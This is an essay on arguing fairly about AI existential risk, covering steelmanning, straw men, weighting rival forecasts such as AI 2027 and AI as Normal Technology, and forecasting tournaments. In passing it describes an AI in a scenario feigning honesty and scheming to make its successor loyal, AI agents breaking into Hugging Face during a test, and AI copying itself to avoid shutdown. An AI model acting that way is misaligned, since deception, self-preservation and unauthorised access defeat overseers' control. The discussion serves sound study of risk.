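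According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, a superintelligence could threaten people only after they had passed several points, and they could stop at any of them. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer, for example, was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues see little promise in the checkpoints that come after superintelligence, since such a system could copy itself, break into other computers or manipulate people before anyone turned it off. They have more hope for stopping beforehand, but that would require people to recognise the danger and cooperate. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. This is relevant evidence, but it concerns one request, and companies' later actions could strengthen or weaken it.

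Swoboda and colleagues say that none of the premises belongs to any particular person. They call the arguments plausible reconstructions, say they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy", and use named critics only as illustrations. This approach has some merit, since an argument can be good even if nobody has stated it properly. Not attributing the premises to individuals also keeps the discussion away from people's motives and avoids claiming that Gebru or Pinker accepts a premise that neither has stated.

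A drawback of assembling an argument from several people's remarks is that nobody can object that it isn't theirs. For the Human Frailty argument, Swoboda and colleagues drew on remarks by several people, including Geoffrey Hinton, whom they cite on the danger of misuse by political actors. Hinton left Google to warn people about AI and would presumably reject the conclusion that takeover scenarios deserve few resources, as perhaps would some of the others. The paper shows that this combination of premises is weak, but not that any critic relied on it. That matters more for judging the critics than for deciding what is true. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute. His affiliation is a reason to want someone from the other side to check the premises, though it doesn't refute anything in the paper.

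Naming the people who hold a view can also introduce errors, but it lets readers find them. Bareis and colleagues list the investor Marc Andreessen among the proponents who spread alarmist claims about AI, and say that his ties to politicians have helped move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. But in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen had called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error. If Bareis and colleagues had written only "Silicon Valley investors", few readers could have noticed the mistake.

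### Charity, steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

The principle of charity is to read an ambiguous text in a way that makes the author's claim reasonable, provided the text supports that reading. Philosophers such as Quine and Donald Davidson used a version of it to explain how we understand other speakers at all. An uncharitable reader might take Pinker's remark "don't build one" as a claim that it would be easy to stop everyone on Earth from building a dangerous AI. A more charitable reading is that nothing forces people to build a machine with every dangerous property at once. Charity wouldn't justify crediting Pinker with a plan for international enforcement, because the remark doesn't contain one.

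Steelmanning goes further by presenting the strongest version of an opposing view that the arguer can construct, whether or not opponents hold it. Someone steelmanning the Distraction Argument might drop three of the four effects and argue that governments have few officials who understand AI, so the hours those officials spend on superintelligence leave fewer for biased software. This argument is better than the version that requires all four effects, and a writer who wants to know whether the conclusion is true should consider it.

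The ideological Turing test checks whether someone can state an opposing view well enough to pass as someone who holds it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011 and named it after Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through written messages. In Caplan's version, a sceptic might write a defence of the claim that AI threatens humanity, and believers would try to pick it out from defences written by fellow believers.

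These standards differ mainly in who can judge whether a view has been stated fairly. Any reader can check a charitable interpretation against the text, but only people who hold the view can decide whether someone has failed the ideological Turing test. The arguer is usually the only judge of a steelman, so it can go wrong without anyone noticing. People strengthen a view by removing what they find silly and adding what they find convincing, and the part they remove may be what the opponent cares about most.

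Gebru, for example, called existential risk a diversion tactic used by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. Her complaint is about who benefits from the story and whether we should trust them. That complaint is missing from the steelman about officials' time, so a writer could refute the steelman completely without answering her. Similarly, a writer who thinks superintelligence is obviously possible might "improve" Narayanan and Kapoor's position into a prediction that it will arrive late. They think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, so a reply about dates wouldn't address their objection.

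Sceptics make the same mistake with risk arguments. Under the heading "Steel-Manning the Other Side", Intelligibberish offers the argument that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies some precaution, because so much is at stake. Some people argue this way, but Coxon and Hubinger don't think the probability is low. Showing that tiny probabilities are a bad basis for policy would not answer either of them.

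Passing the ideological Turing test shows that a writer can sound like a holder of the view, but that may only require repeating familiar slogans. If the holders rely on a bad argument, an accurate statement of their view will include it, and a better argument for the same view may go unanswered. Opponents also disagree among themselves. In *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher writes that he agrees with neither side. He considers the risk "absolutely real" but so distant that work on both capabilities and safety should simply continue. A summary of "the sceptical view" that satisfied Marcus might not satisfy this researcher, so a writer has to say whose view the summary covers.

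For most purposes, it makes sense to state a rival view first in terms its holders would accept, and then add a steelman under a separate label, such as "a stronger argument, which Gebru does not make, would be". Fairness to Gebru requires the accurate statement, and the steelman helps test whether the conclusion is true.

### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin argued in 2006 that the straw man has two forms. In the familiar one, the arguer distorts an opponent's position and attacks the distortion. In the other, which they called the weak man, the arguer accurately reports the other side's weakest argument and treats refuting it as refuting the whole side. In 2011, Aikin and John Casey added the hollow man, an invented view that the arguer attributes to nobody in particular, often with a phrase like "some people say".

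Bareis and colleagues come close to a straw man when they describe longtermism, a moral view that has influenced many people who worry about AI. They write that it considers the lives of all possible future people "more valuable than those currently living on Earth". Longtermists usually claim that future people matter as much as we do and that there may be vastly more of them. The description could mean that future lives are more valuable in total, which many longtermists would accept, but readers could easily take it to mean that each future person matters more than each living one. The risk argument also doesn't depend on longtermism, since an AI that killed everyone by 2036 would kill people who are alive now.

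An honest attempt to make an argument more exact can also distort it. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and computer chips, so it would want to preserve humanity. Swoboda and colleagues turned this into a checkpoint at which people might give up control of resources. They then replied that a superintelligence could acquire resources without human assistance, for instance by making money on financial markets or manipulating public opinion. But an AI that pays or tricks people into running power stations still needs those people. By recasting the argument as a list of human choices, Swoboda and colleagues left out its original point about what the AI would have reason to do.

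A critic looking for a weak man will find several in academic journals. Some of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed link loss of control to consciousness, and one predicts that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. A critic can fairly report that people publish such claims, but it would be unfair to use them to dismiss the whole risk argument, because Grace's outline doesn't require an AI to be conscious. On the other side, a writer who answered only Eric Schmidt would also be attacking a weak man. Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues quote him, but they also discuss Richards's more careful argument and mention in a footnote that Schmidt seems to have changed his mind.

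A hollow man, a view attributed to opponents that none of them holds, is harder to prove because someone may hold almost any view. Intelligibberish claims that people who work on AI safety treat their assumptions as obvious, and that "fast takeoff" scenarios ignore the need for factories and electricity, but it doesn't name any such scenario. Grace had questioned the assumptions one by one in a long essay, and Soares at least had a reply about physical obstacles, even if Xing would find it inadequate. The Human Frailty argument may be a hollow man of the opposite camp. If none of the people behind it accepts both its premises and its conclusion, its failure doesn't count against them.

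### Quote, restate, check, reply

Most of these mistakes are easy to catch if somebody who holds the view sees the summary before publication. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, crediting the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, advised critics to restate a position so well that its holder wishes they had put it that way. A practical procedure would be:

1. Quote the rival's own statement of the point at issue, from the original source, and record its date.
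2. Restate the argument in full, marking any premise you have supplied yourself.
3. Ask someone who holds the view whether they would defend the restatement and what it leaves out. Revise it until they accept it, or report what they still dispute.
4. Only then write the reply, and aim it at the version they accepted.

Quoting a rival view lets readers check a summary of it, which helps even when the summary is wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that many leading proponents of AI treat superintelligence as inevitable. As part of its evidence, it quotes the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse as saying that, for business to go on as usual, current trends "must effectively grind to a halt". Readers can see from the quotation that the remark is about what will happen if the trends continue, and that it leaves open whether people could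 stop them.

It is best to send the restatement without the reply, so that the person checking it judges only the summary. Someone who holds the view may still reject an accurate summary because it makes a weakness too obvious. In that case, the writer can print the objection next to the summary and let readers compare them. If a critic is dead or doesn't answer, a colleague who shares the view can check the summary, or the writer can look for places where the critic corrected earlier misreadings. For an important argument, the writer can use a stricter, blind test by putting the summary among several statements by people who hold the view and asking others who hold it to pick out the summary.

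Richards and his co-authors, for example, wrote that "we are as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". A restatement to send them might read, "A superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and it would know this. It would therefore have reason to keep us alive until machines could run the whole economy. We are far from such an economy, and we will have many chances to decide against building one."

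If they accepted this, a writer could leave out the point about financial markets and reply that a superintelligence could need people and still rule them. It might keep humans alive as workers, make every important decision itself, and use the time to automate their jobs. Swoboda and colleagues could not have relied on the first part of this reply, because they chose to treat existential risk primarily as extinction risk, which leaves out a loss of control that everyone survives.

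## Weighing other forecasts of AI development

An alternative forecast such as Narayanan and Kapoor's competes with a risk argument as a whole, so whoever makes the argument has to judge how likely that alternative future is and how dangerous it would be. Almost every estimate of existential risk from AI depends on these judgements, even when its author describes only one future.

### Adding up the risk

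Suppose a writer lists several forecasts, defined so that exactly one of them will turn out to be right. The overall risk is the sum, over all the forecasts, of each one's probability times the risk if it holds:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(forecast) × P(catastrophe, given that forecast)

Here is an example for the risk of catastrophe by 2050. All the numbers are invented.

| Forecast | Probability | Risk if it holds | Contribution to the total |
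|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gradual progress | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Everything not listed | 20% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 7 to 11% |

An author who describes only the fast case would suggest a risk of 20%, roughly two to three times what they believe. They could do this without writing anything false, since the risk is 20% if progress is fast. A sceptic who describes only the gradual case makes the opposite mistake and suggests 2%.

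The table also helps show where readers disagree. A reader who gives fast progress 10% and gradual progress 70% gets a total of 3.4 to 7.4%. A reader who keeps the original weights but thinks the gradual case has a 10% risk gets 11 to 15%. Risk arguments usually focus mostly on the fast case, but here doubting that the gradual case is safe changes the total by about as much as a large change in the expected pace of progress.

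The weights apply to broad categories, and a detailed story is much less likely than the category it illustrates. If a story contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. An author who gives fast progress a 30% chance therefore can't give a detailed story of it the same chance, and a critic who shows that one episode in the story is far-fetched has given little reason to doubt the category. Eli Lifland, who helped create the best-known story of fast progress, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out a future in detail is still valuable even if that future is unlikely.

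### Futures nobody has thought of

Philosophers call the row for everything not listed the catch-all. Leaving it out amounts to claiming that one of the listed forecasts must be right. Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives is a general reason to distrust such claims. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory by eliminating the rivals they could think of, when a theory nobody had yet thought of fit their evidence just as well. Darwin, for example, thought that the parts of the body shed tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. It apparently didn't occur to him that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. If good scientists have kept missing serious alternatives, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

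People who forecast AI have less evidence than Darwin had, and they have already made mistakes. Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, wrote a forecast in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss it in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but note that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, as he has conceded. They add that the harm chatbots can do by flattering disturbed users surprised most observers, whereas the AI manipulation of elections that many people expected had not materialised.

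How large the catch-all should be depends on how the writer defines the other categories. "Superhuman AI by 2035" and "superhuman AI later or never" cover every possibility, so a list of those two needs no catch-all. But surprises then fall within the two categories and make the risk figure for each less reliable.

The invented range for the catch-all also assumes that no unlisted future is more dangerous than fast progress. Without that assumption, the catch-all's risk could be anything up to 100%, and the total risk could be as high as 27%. Unconceived alternatives are a reason to widen the range, but they don't favour either side.

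### Two forecasts from April 2025

The two forecasts that people most often contrast appeared two weeks apart. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and described month by month how it might happen. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

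In the story, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds AI systems that are good at AI research and uses them to build better ones. By early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. In March 2027, the company has a superhuman coder, a system that does the programming work of the best human engineer faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because programming is not the only bottleneck. The systems then get better at choosing experiments, and the speed-up reaches tenfold in June and fiftyfold in September. By then, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are thinking at about 50 times human speed, and superintelligence arrives in December.

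In AI 2027, OpenBrain mostly trains Agent-4 to succeed at difficult tasks and can check its honesty only in narrow areas. As a result, Agent-4 learns to seem honest, acquires goals of its own and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers find suggestive evidence of this, somebody leaks their memo, and OpenBrain has to decide whether to stop using the model while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The story has one ending in which the company races on and another in which it slows down and humans stay in control.

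*AI 2027* is more qualified than its title suggests. Its authors thought the events of 2027 could happen about five times faster or slower. They explained in a later note that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can easily have a less than even chance of being right. They also say that if the systems that first automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, people will notice misaligned goals more easily and the story will be much more hopeful. In the table, this claim affects the risk if progress is fast, and a reader can dispute it without disputing the speed.

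Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges in a laboratory in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", which expects progress to come from repeated exchanges between research and use. Somebody invents a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and eventually organisations, laws and habits change. Each stage has its own pace, which is why Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the essay, puts the large economic and social effects on a "timescale of decades".

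Their main example is the self-driving car. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which in turn improved the software. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, went through a similar loop in hours, but the cars took more than two decades because nobody could safely expand testing very far in each round. Narayanan's slides on the essay add the electrification of factories. Another case is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

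Narayanan and Kapoor also make a separate argument about safety, that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people gain power from their tools, including AI. They say in the original essay that humans can keep control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, using methods such as auditing systems before release and monitoring them afterwards. They also make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

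### How each team answered the other

The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, replied later in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at length and disputes six of its claims. The team acknowledges that its main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, which the essay barely discusses. It expects that within two to ten years AI systems will begin building better AI systems, in a loop that continues until the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe no longer matter.

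They give two replies to the claim that AI will spread slowly. The first is that hospitals and courts are unusually cautious, and the boldest users set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement. The second, better reply is that the users who matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, along with governments and armed forces. A company can use its newest model for its own research the day it finishes training it, so evidence about hospitals is a poor guide to how fast self-improvement could go.

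This answers the claim about speed inside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how a system that is brilliant at research would gain power outside it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could use superintelligence to remove other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies. But that assumes intelligence can overcome such bottlenecks, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Soares's reply to Xing about making viruses had the same gap. The authors respond better to the charge that superintelligence is an incoherent idea. They say that there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but that Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and that anyone who ignored this would predict both Mozart and the shrew badly.

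Narayanan and Kapoor decided not to answer the reply point by point. In the guide in AI as Normal Technology, they say that Alexander, who co-wrote it, had mostly talked past them and that they would probably talk past him in turn. They did respond on self-improvement, which they don't expect to lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems and better technical design can't remove them. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if people achieve recursive self-improvement.

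This answers the other team's strongest claim directly but incompletely. *AI 2027* already includes obstacles to building. Its huge workforce of Agent-4 copies speeds up research by only 50 times because computing power for experiments is scarce. To refute the forecast, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that the obstacles are much larger than that, and the guide contains no estimate of their size. Their point about deployment also assumes that dangerous systems do their harm after release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. If a test with access to the outside world counts as deployment, then so does a company's use of AI in its own research, where most of *AI 2027* takes place.

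The two teams also disagree about the present. Narayanan and Kapoor counter the 76% figure for doctors with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions and the doctors surveyed may have differed, but neither team explains the gap. Anyone who uses one of these figures should find out what the respondents were asked and mention the other figure.

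The teams misunderstood each other about human abilities. Alexander's team argued that there was no reason for evolution on the savannah to have made people as good at forecasting as anyone could be. Narayanan and Kapoor had explicitly rejected a biological idea of human ability and were talking about trained people with tools. The reply also describes how forecasting has improved since the 1980s, as researchers identified talented individuals, combined their judgements and gave them better software. Alexander's team takes this improvement as evidence that there is no ceiling near the present level, while Narayanan and Kapoor take it as evidence that people become more capable as their tools improve. More argument is unlikely to settle this, but a contest between an AI system and well-equipped forecasters might.

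Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that we could find out through research whether it is. The AI Futures Project compares this to early March 2020, when some people thought a Covid pandemic too speculative to worry about because it required unproven assumptions. The arithmetic supports the AI Futures Project, since a risk that is equally likely to be zero or 20% counts as 10% until somebody finds out which it is. But Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that nobody has good grounds for assigning those odds, and that a government needs better grounds to restrict people's freedom. The Covid example shows only what a sensible person should expect, so it doesn't answer their objection about what a state can justify.

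### Why the average isn't a middle position

Many readers have looked for a position halfway between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly hard, because each account is a coherent set of beliefs about causes, and combining parts of both may lead to contradictions. For the same reason, they expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale". When the other team asked them what 2035 or 2045 would look like, they replied that such detailed scenarios only make sense within that team's worldview.

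The weighted sum does not require a middle position. Someone can give each forecast a probability of 40% and keep 20% for the catch-all without describing a world that combines the two. It would be a mistake to turn the average into a prediction. If one side expects superintelligence around 2030 and the other not for many decades, concluding that it will probably arrive around 2050 would be making a third forecast, which would need its own mechanism.

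Some mixtures are consistent, however. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. AI might take decades to change the economy and still be hard to control. To include this possibility, a writer could split the gradual case in the table into 40% where control is easy, with a 1% risk, and 10% where it is hard, with a 6% risk. The total contribution is still 1%, but more than half of it now comes from the case where control is hard, which a writer would miss by assuming that gradual development is safe.

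Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates or probabilities, so writers have to decide for themselves how much weight to give the forecast, and they should say so. The AI Futures Project does this when it infers from an analogy with industrialisation and electrification that the period of normal technology might last 50 to 100 years, and says that this is its own guess at Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

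### Ranges and surveys

Official reports tend to present alternatives as a range. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, treats several paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, continue at about its current rate, or accelerate sharply, for instance if AI systems speed up AI research. Writers can check their own list of rival forecasts against this range, since a list with no room for one of these paths is probably too short. But the paths describe capabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is compatible with all of them because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities advance quickly.

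The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, tried to get probabilities from a panel of experts it surveys regularly about AI. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030, which also cover capabilities but not adoption. In the slow scenario, AI can book a family holiday, write a decent short story and do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. In the rapid one, it writes prize-winning novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. FRI originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

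Critics objected that the slow scenario was already very ambitious and that, because it was the lowest option, respondents might take it as the least they should expect. One of the report's authors replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so anyone who expected less could still pick "slow", and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply is reasonable in that an expert who expected no progress at all could answer consistently. But that expert would give the same answer as one who expected the slow scenario in full, so the 28% doesn't show how many experts expect no progress.

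The other criticism was more damaging. FRI had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of changes so dramatic that everybody will choose "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody will, might also answer 30%, the average of the two outcomes. Only the second person has given a probability of rapid progress. FRI accepted the point and in December 2025 corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Anyone who had used 23% as the formula's weight for fast progress would have to remove it.

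Wording can matter even more with very unlikely events. In a 2023 survey, also by FRI, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage. When they were asked for odds and given examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The medians differ by a factor of 750,000, so a writer who cites a survey figure for extinction should quote the question too.

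### Changing the weights

New evidence should change the weights only to the extent that the forecasts disagreed about how likely it was. Suppose some finding was 60% likely if progress is fast and 30% likely if it is gradual. Fast progress started with a weight of 30% and gradual progress with 50%, so the odds between them go from 3:5 to 6:5. Nobody can say how likely the finding was under the catch-all, because its contents are unknown. If the finding could have been anything from impossible to certain under the catch-all, the total risk in the invented example goes from 7–11% to roughly 7–15%, and a cautious reader's lower figure hardly changes.

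Both teams have told readers something about what would change their minds. Kokotajlo and his co-authors added dated notes to *AI 2027*, including one from July 2025 that moved their median for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half. This is good practice, but far more people will remember the title than the notes. Narayanan and Kapoor said that neither disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. This is reasonable because their view doesn't depend on capabilities stalling, but it means that most AI news can't test it. A comment in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reports that someone, apparently Narayanan, admitted that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. People would have to agree on what "worked"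 means before they could check this.

By the autumn of 2026, some of the evidence counted against each forecast. *AI 2027* relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. That length had been doubling every four months since 2024, and *AI 2027* projected that if growth kept accelerating, systems could do tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the best system it had tested, in March, at 16 hours or more, with 50% reliability. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from there takes about seven doublings, so the length would have to double about every seven weeks to get there by March 2027, even at 50% reliability rather than 80%. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable,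 so the real figure may have been higher, but the published timetable looks too fast.

The mechanism described in *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up AI research, has held up better than its timetable. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, so the figure can't confirm the multipliers in *AI 2027*. It counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement.

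Their account of slow effects has held up well in at least one industry that adopted AI early. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. The evidence is less favorable to their prediction about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The prediction may still hold as worded, because giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, but AI clearly outperformed trained people at a closely related task. The break-in at Hugging Face also makes it more difficult to believe the guide's claim that controlling such systems is not particularly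 hard.

None of this rules out either forecast. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view remains popular mainly because people, including the essay's author, would like it to be true. That might be why the view is popular, but it is no reason to think it less likely.

A forecast that events have disproved needs a much shorter reply. Some people who turned to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay after GPT-5 seem to have concluded that AI had stopped improving. A writer can answer them briefly by noting that METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at under four hours and, within a year, measured another system's at 16 hours or more. But this doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who never predicted a standstill. Similarly, if 2028 begins without superintelligence, critics will be right to say that the timetable in *AI 2027* failed, but they will still have to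 answer anyone who expects the same loop of self-improvement to begin in 2031.

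## Testing the case with people who disagree

Someone who follows the advice so far works mostly alone, consulting an opponent only to check a summary. Researchers have tried a more demanding approach, in which they had people who disagree about AI argue for weeks or months and recorded everyone's estimates along the way.

### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of highly accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The institute gave participants incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

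Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion made no material difference to either group's views.

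These figures are easy to mix up. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director gives 6% and 1% as the figures for extinction from any cause, but later recalls them as the figures for extinction from AI.

The groups' short-range forecasts don't show which group to trust about 2100. Across 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer, though a forecast about mathematics is weak evidence about whether such a system would kill anyone. More questions resolve by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get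 right and wrong in the largest existential risk* proposes using them to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks.

The most useful result for a writer may be that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of that risk. Someone who makes this mistake will probably assume that readers already accept the main premises, and will leave out replies those readers need. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent advances were hype. He was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them.

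McCluskey also complained that he hadn't noticed any participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments for AI extinction before, and that two months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. Another participant, Damien Laird, said that comments and messages seemed to drop off as the tournament went on. If they were right, the tournament showed only that superficial engagement doesn't change minds.

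### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

FRI responded with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, under rules both sides accept. It lasted eight weeks, in April and May 2023. FRI chose 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and expected them to put the risk above 10%.

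Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each of them also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls and intervened on the forum when an exchange became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, partly because FRI gave the sceptics extra reading about AI risk and three question-and-answer sessions with experts on it. The study was therefore a better test of whether sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments than of whether concerned participants would worry less if they knew the replies.

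These were the groups' estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it's hard to say that they moved in any direction. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking AI more seriously, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. So at least half of those changes had little to do with what the sceptics said.

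Another of the six lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe by moving some probability to an AI "takeover". The study counted only extinction, or a collapse that leaves either fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which people survive but permanently lose control would not count, so this participant may have been as worried at the end as at the beginning.

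The definition explains only some of the gap between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the sceptical group, so the dispute wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

### Whether each side understood the other

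The first of FRI's four hypotheses about the disagreement was that people hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other. To test it, FRI asked all participants at the end for the best three arguments on each side, then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view.

The lists matched fairly well. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for high risk is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants attributed all three points to them. As reasons for concern, both groups listed fast recent progress, the difficulty of alignment, commercial pressure to be careless, and the worry that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

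The lists also differ. Sceptics argued that 2100 is too soon for an AI capable of causing extinction, even if one comes eventually. Their opponents listed no clear counterpart to this argument, although a couple of people mentioned doubts about very fast economic growth. Concerned participants argued that humanity's *survival* also requires many things to go right. Sceptics left this out of their version of the concerned case, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study. Instead, they often credited the other side with the argument that even unlikely disasters deserve precautions, which people who put the risk at 20% hardly need. Participants had only three arguments to list for each side, so they may have known about points they left out.

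FRI regarded all this as moderate evidence against the first hypothesis, which seems about right. The study did not include a blind ideological Turing test, and FRI didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't. Karger was right to say in his interview that there was no evidence people would have agreed after 1,000 hours instead of 50 to 100, but nobody has tried 1,000 hours.

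### How a crux works

The second hypothesis was that the groups disagreed about the distant future because they expected different things by 2030. If so, it should be possible to find good cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the disputed conclusion.

In an invented example, a believer puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. They consider whether, by 2030, an AI system will copy itself to outside computers to avoid shutdown. The believer gives this a 30% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 30% if it happened and lower it to about 15.7% if it didn't. The sceptic gives it a 5% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk to 1% if it happened and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't.

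Each person's possible estimates have to average out to the current one, once each is weighted by how likely that person thinks it is:

Believer: 0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

Sceptic: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.05% ≈ 0.1%

If the believer's average came to 25%, the believer would already expect the evidence to support a higher estimate and should raise it now. People often fail this check. They say that an event would alarm them but forget that its absence should reassure them.

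| | Believer | Sceptic | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points | 200 to 1 |
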